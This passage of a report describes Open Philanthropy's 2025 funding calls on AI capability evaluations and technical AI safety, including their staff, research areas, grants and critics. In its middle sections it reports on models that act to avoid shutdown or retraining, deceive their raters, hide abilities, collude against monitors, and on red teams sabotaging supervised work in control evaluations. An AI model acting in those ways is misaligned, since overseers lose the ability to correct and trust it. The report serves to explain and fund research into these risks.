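Open Philanthropy's lists may also be missing grants that came from the call, because a grant paid for by one of the 20 outside donors would not necessarily appear in them. The closing notice expressed excitement about the grants so far but gave no number or total, although Open Philanthropy had published a total for the benchmarks call.

### The 2025 call on capability evaluations

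While the governance call was still open, Open Philanthropy issued a narrower one on tests of what AI systems can do. The new call was out by 5 February 2025, the same week as the call on technical AI safety. Catherine Brewer "largely drafted" it with Alex Lawsen, according to its closing credit. Brewer had then been at Open Philanthropy for about seven months. Lawsen had joined in August 2023 and now works on the governance of AI companies, according to Coefficient Giving's *Alex Lawsen*. Seven outsiders commented on drafts, and the pair also thanked colleagues including Cotra and Nadeau.

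The authorship of the capability evaluations call is clearer than that of the governance call, but its byline is less clear. The forum announcement, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* (2025), appeared under a user's initials. One reader said they had overlooked it because it seemed to be an anonymous person's reaction to the news. Brewer's post on the governance team suggests that Muehlhauser's team was responsible.

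Brewer and Lawsen started from "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees to take a precaution, such as pausing training or tightening security, if its model turns out to have a certain ability. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept the same commitment, because it requires no action until the ability appears. But the commitment only works if someone can measure the ability reliably, and Open Philanthropy did not think existing tests were good enough. It offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant for work in three areas.

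**Benchmarks for AI agents** had to be much harder than the ones Open Philanthropy had asked for in 2023, and more closely tied to catastrophic risks.

| | 2023 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any task with important real-world effects | Abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe |
| Difficulty | At least one task that takes a typical expert a few hours | Tasks that challenge world-class experts, probably for days |
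| Meaning of a high score | A skeptic should take rapid automation more seriously | Compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm |
| Gradual scoring | One of three priorities | A bonus |

The call listed four kinds of ability: doing AI research, mastering unfamiliar adversarial environments, undermining human oversight, and carrying out cyberattacks from start to finish. Applicants could propose another if they explained how a catastrophe would depend on it. Brewer and Lawsen raised the difficulty because models' scores on existing tests were rising so quickly. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, had recently risen from 56% to 87.7%, while human experts scored 69.7%.

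**The science of evaluation.** A test result describes a model at one point in time, and it can be too low if the testers gave the model poor tools or instructions. The call invited research on how much results improve with better tools and instructions, whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones, and whether testers can tell when a model has been trained to hide an ability.

**Access for outside evaluators.** Developers have an incentive to play down the risks of their models, but giving outsiders direct access creates a security risk. Cryptography might solve this by letting a company prove how its model did on a test without handing the model over. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that doing this for the largest models would take significant breakthroughs.

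The most basic criticism came from a commenter on the announcement, who called the companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and argued that no decision could be based on benchmarks like Cybench. The person who posted the announcement replied that companies were not the main audience, and that governance proposals already drew on such tests, but the tests would have to become harder before anyone could rely on them. This reply partly concedes the criticism, but it is also a reason to fund better tests.

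A week before the 1 April deadline, a staff member reported in *Evals projects I'd like to see* (2025) that many strong benchmark proposals had come in, but that there was still plenty of room in the other two areas. The staff member was most excited about outside access, so the applications did not match those priorities very well.

By 14 April the call had closed, and Open Philanthropy was sending late applicants to the general governance call. It is unclear which grants followed. Kang's project would have suited the area on the science of evaluation, but Good Ventures' wording suggests it was funded through the general call. A project on benchmarks could have ended up there through this redirection.

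## Who ran the 2025 technical AI safety call, and what did it pay for?

Peter Favaloro's technical AI safety team ran the call. Favaloro, Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau announced it on 6 February 2025, with a plan to spend about $40 million over five months. The call helped the team raise its total giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, but the call's share of those totals is unknown. The two grants most clearly tied to it went to Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University.

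### The three people who announced it

According to Coefficient Giving, Favaloro studied public policy at Princeton, worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, and then researched the economics of public goods at the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. At Open Philanthropy he advised the leadership on how to divide money between causes before he succeeded Ajeya Cotra.

Mendel and Nadeau had the technical backgrounds. Mendel had been in the job for about three months when the call went out. He had worked on interpretability at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and on models of pandemics, according to Open Philanthropy's staff page *Jake Mendel*, which listed him as a program associate in November 2025. MATS called him a program officer in 2026, and by November 2026 he had moved to another team as "Senior Program Officer, Short Timelines Special Projects", according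 to Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel*. Nadeau had researched interpretability and robustness, which is how well a model keeps working when someone tries to make it fail. He had also helped draft the 2023 benchmarks call, and in 2026 he was a program officer on the technical team.

It is less clear who wrote the call. Unlike the benchmarks and capability evaluations calls, neither the technical call nor the long guide to its research areas, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), ends with a drafting credit. Staff said only that they had chosen the areas "in consultation with our technical advisors", whom they did not name. Favaloro, Mendel and Nadeau probably wrote much of the call, since the team had only three grantmakers around that time, but their byline doesn't prove it.

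Cotra is not known to have helped with the drafting. Berger wrote that Cotra had decided in 2024 to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years.

### Two scenarios

The team wanted research that would help in either of two situations.

In the first, AI agents become about as capable as people. In early 2025 agents could match experts on exams and on some tasks that take a few hours, but they failed at many that take an expert a day. The team thought it wise to prepare for AI that could automate most knowledge work within a few years. It worried most that such systems might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. It called the reasons for expecting this "plausible (but not conclusive)". Models had sometimes acted to avoid being turned off or retrained, and no developer had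 yet built a model that reliably followed its own safety rules.

The second scenario is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Human-level systems could speed up progress past that level by doing AI research themselves. Most safety techniques might then no longer work, because they depend on the AI being unable to completely outsmart the people overseeing it. Training on human feedback, for example, rewards a model that deceives its raters as long as they don't notice. Monitoring fails if models can collude invisibly or can tell a test from a real opportunity to cause harm. The team was far from confident that any existing technique would still work, and wanted basic research that would let people predict how a model will act in untested situations.

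### The 21 research areas

Open Philanthropy sorted the research into 21 areas in five groups. It starred its eight favorites and held proposals in three others to a higher standard. Applicants could propose projects outside the list, but these had lower priority.

| Group | Areas | Starred | Higher bar | Typical research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Attacking models and their safeguards to find failures, then fixing them |
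| Sophisticated misbehavior | 5 | 2 | 0 | Finding out when models deceive people, hide abilities or trick their raters |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to understand, monitor or change its behavior |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Predicting behavior without having to understand every detail of a model |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Clarifying the risks, or inventing new ways to align superintelligence |

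One starred area was control evaluations, in which two teams of researchers compete. A blue team builds a system in which AI models do valuable work under supervision. A red team then takes over the models and tries to sabotage the work before the blue team catches it. If even a strong red team fails, a developer has some reason to trust the system with a model that covertly tries to do harm.

**Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment**, also starred, covered inputs that make a model break its developers' rules. The team wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. It excluded cases in which the model merely misunderstands or makes things up, since it expected those mistakes to fade as models improve. The team preferred cases that start with an innocent request because, for its purposes, a model that does harm unasked is more worrying than one that is insecure enough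 to comply with a harmful request.

Research on **estimating rare misbehavior** is more mathematical. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion conversations, a test of a million will probably miss it, but it may still happen once the model has enough users. The team wanted methods that estimate such small probabilities from the model's internal activity. It suggested trying them first on events common enough to count directly, so that researchers could check the estimates.

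The favorites are weighted toward the first scenario. Six of the eight involve attacking current models or studying their misbehavior, while the one area devoted to new approaches for superintelligence had a higher bar. The preference for experiments is explicit in the guide's section on theory, which advises researchers to answer questions about current models by experiment wherever they can and to keep theory for questions that experiments can't settle.

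### What the evaluators already knew

The team admitted that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a list of the most important problems. The staff's backgrounds support this. Nadeau had worked on robustness, the main subject of the first group of areas, and both he and Mendel had worked on interpretability, the main subject of the third. Those two groups contain 12 of the 21 areas.

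But people who knew the field well seem to have been harder to impress. Only one of the seven transparency areas, the one on practical applications, got a star. The team noted that interpretability had rarely beaten methods that ignore a model's internals, and it wanted less reliance on sparse autoencoders, then the most popular tool for finding the concepts a model represents.

The staff's unfamiliarity with the research probably mattered more. For each of the three areas with a higher bar, Open Philanthropy warned that its staff "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". They also thought that two subjects, more transparent model designs and the theory of agency, had attracted more intellectual interest than their progress justified. Telling applicants this before they spent weeks on a proposal was helpful. Still, a good idea about superintelligence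 could have been turned down because nobody on a very small team recognized it. As a partial remedy, the team offered planning grants of three or six months for people with new ideas to develop them into full proposals.

### How applications worked

Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, much shorter than the two to five pages the 2021 alignment call had required. Staff aimed to reply within two weeks and invite promising applicants to send plans and a budget. Those documents and a short video call would probably be enough for a small grant, but larger grants needed more discussion.

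Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. They could pay for:

- research expenses, such as computing time;
- a single project, usually lasting six months to two years;
- the start-up costs of a new academic lab;
- general support for an existing research nonprofit;
- a new research organization, or a new team at an existing one.

New organizations faced more checks and a higher bar. The team limited overheads, the share an institution takes for its general costs, to 10% of a project's direct costs. Universities that waive overheads on gifts could ask for the money as a gift.

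The team deliberately made it easy to apply. Graduate students were eligible, newcomers to safety research were welcome, and people could apply even if they weren't sure they would accept the money. The team described the call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was.

Open Philanthropy had planned to spend the call's money in five months, but it was still open to new proposals after seven. In the original version of *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), staff hoped to decide within about two months of an application. They later changed this to two months from the full proposal. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but the form stayed open until 15 July for people whom staff had told to revise and resubmit. Others could still apply during those three months if they accepted slower replies and a higher bar. The team also dropped a July deadline for full proposals, saying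 that it wanted to spread out the work, and kept considering them into August and September.

### Why 2024 was slow

In March 2025, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety in 2024 had been too slow and that "we're now playing catchup". The main reasons he gave were that the organization had struggled to hire qualified senior people and had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. He thought it had then been too slow to see how progress in AI was changing the value of this research. Once models were capable enough to show some of the predicted problems, such as exploiting the limits of human oversight, researchers could study those problems directly and test remedies.

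By early 2025 the team believed that the field was short of money and people, and no longer short of useful lines of research, according to the annual letter that Coefficient Giving published in March 2026. This is why the new call was so much broader than the benchmarks call.

### What the totals count

Open Philanthropy and its successor have published three different figures for 2024.

| Published | 2024 | 2025 | What the figure counts |
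|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About $50 million | Not given | Commitments to technical AI safety research projects |
| March 2026 | $46 million | $157 million | All giving by the technical AI safety team |
| September 2026 | $168 million | $351 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together |

The first two figures probably cover nearly the same grants, and Berger's is probably a rounded early count. The third, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), is much larger because it also includes security and fieldbuilding, which includes training people for AI safety careers.

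The technical team's giving therefore more than tripled. The team made over 200 grants in 2025, averaging less than $800,000 each. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's grants for all its work on AI risk totaled just over $450 million by May 2025, according to its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

According to the annual letter, the call helped produce this growth, but the letter doesn't separate the call's grants from renewals and other grants the team made in the usual way. The increase was $111 million, almost three times the $40 million planned for the call. Either the team spent far more on the call than planned, which it had said it might do if the applications were good, or much of the growth came from other grants.

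The faster approval process for this call also helped, though the letter does not describe what changed. By March 2026 other teams were considering a similar process. By September 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and the 2025 call may have been a trial of that rule.

### Grants that can be traced

Huan Sun received Ohio State's first two grants from the call, according to the university's data analytics institute, TDAI (2025), which did not give the sums. One pays for research on computer-use agents, which operate a computer on a person's behalf and can act against the person's intentions even when the request is harmless. The team had asked for almost exactly this research in its starred area on unintentional misalignment.

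Sun's other project studies the limits of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. One is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to work out that B is A. A summary by the grants database Granted AI also mentions failures at multi-step reasoning. This project fits the 21 areas less closely, though the team did want theoretical work on why models generalize well in some cases and badly in others.

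Two grants to the University of California, Berkeley, may also have come from the call:

| Project lead | Date | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | May 2025 | $2,587,634 over three years | Computing power for his lab's AI safety research |
| Emma Pierson | June 2025 | $499,597 over three years | A study of how frontier models behave |

Steinhardt had helped write the 2021 alignment call, and Open Philanthropy had already supported him in March 2022, so he could easily have received this grant without applying through an open call. But computing power was one of the expenses the team had offered to cover, and the date fits. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* links the grant only to the general program on AI risk.

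Pierson's project expands on a paper she had already published, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior*. In that paper, she used sparse autoencoders to find features of a text that predict an outcome, such as a restaurant review's star rating, and then had a language model turn those features into testable hypotheses. The project would fit the starred area on practical uses of interpretability, but that is weaker evidence of a link to the call than Ohio State's direct attribution.

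Four grants are a small sample of more than 200. As with the governance call, the public database omits most grants from outside donors, and Berger wrote in March 2025 that Open Philanthropy might retire the database.

### Too little work on alignment?

The team posted its guide on LessWrong as *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* and invited criticism of its priorities. One commenter welcomed the call but was sad to see so little about alignment. By their count, only one area, on alternatives to adversarial training, was directly about alignment, while most of the others were about evaluation or basic science that might prove useful later.

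The commenter especially wanted more research on amplified oversight and on MONA, a training method the commenter had worked on. In amplified oversight, AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to judge alone, and developers train models on the resulting judgments. In one version, two AI systems debate and a judge picks the winner. MONA rewards a model for steps that an overseer approves of in advance, not for how those steps turn out later, so training gives the model no incentive to learn a trick that works only over many steps.

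Another commenter doubted that more money for such work would achieve much, because AI companies would develop these methods anyway if they made models more useful, and probably wouldn't adopt them otherwise. The first commenter gave the example of a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks to make its programs run faster. Its developers might blame the resulting bugs on bad luck rather than the training method, and research comparing the two methods could show them the cause. The second commenter found this plausible, and the two agreed that the call had left out some promising research on debate.

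The criticism of the list seems right. The new call was much more varied than the team's 2024 grants, but a large part of it was still about finding failures. The first commenter also gave a good reason for this: research on training methods often needs nearly state-of-the-art models and a lot of computing power, so it suits AI companies better than the academics and nonprofits the team was mostly trying to reach.

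A different complaint came from a reader who asked why the team didn't pay for useful research after it was finished, when its value would be easier to judge. Large rewards for success would also encourage people to try ideas that will probably fail. Paying afterward would work for researchers who can find an investor to cover their costs in the meantime, but it would do little for a graduate student who needs computing time now.

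### Bigger grants and a search for founders

In 2026 the team has moved further toward seeking out projects instead of waiting for applications. It now has a chief of staff, Ben Bateman, and takes on MATS fellows as junior grantmakers. Fellows help investigate proposals and look for neglected projects to pitch to people who could run them. They may also write parts of future calls, which usually involves a long literature review and conversations with many outsiders.

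Grants have become much larger. Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, one of the groups that developed control evaluations. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving helped invent AI debate, so some of the money may fund the kind of research that the LessWrong commenter found missing from the call. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

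Coefficient Giving can also make large grants very quickly. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Large grants made this quickly depend heavily on the judgment of the few people involved.

Ryan Fugate led the work on Project Tailwind, the call for founders that Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026. The introduction to *Project Tailwind* is signed "Emily, Jake, Ryan", presumably Emily Oehlsen, Mendel and Fugate. The program uses talent scouts, pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders, and holds pitch days and workshops with other organizations. In the 2025 call, proposals for new organizations faced a higher bar than any other type of grant. Tailwind's staff are looking for such proposals, especially from people now working at the leading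 AI companies.
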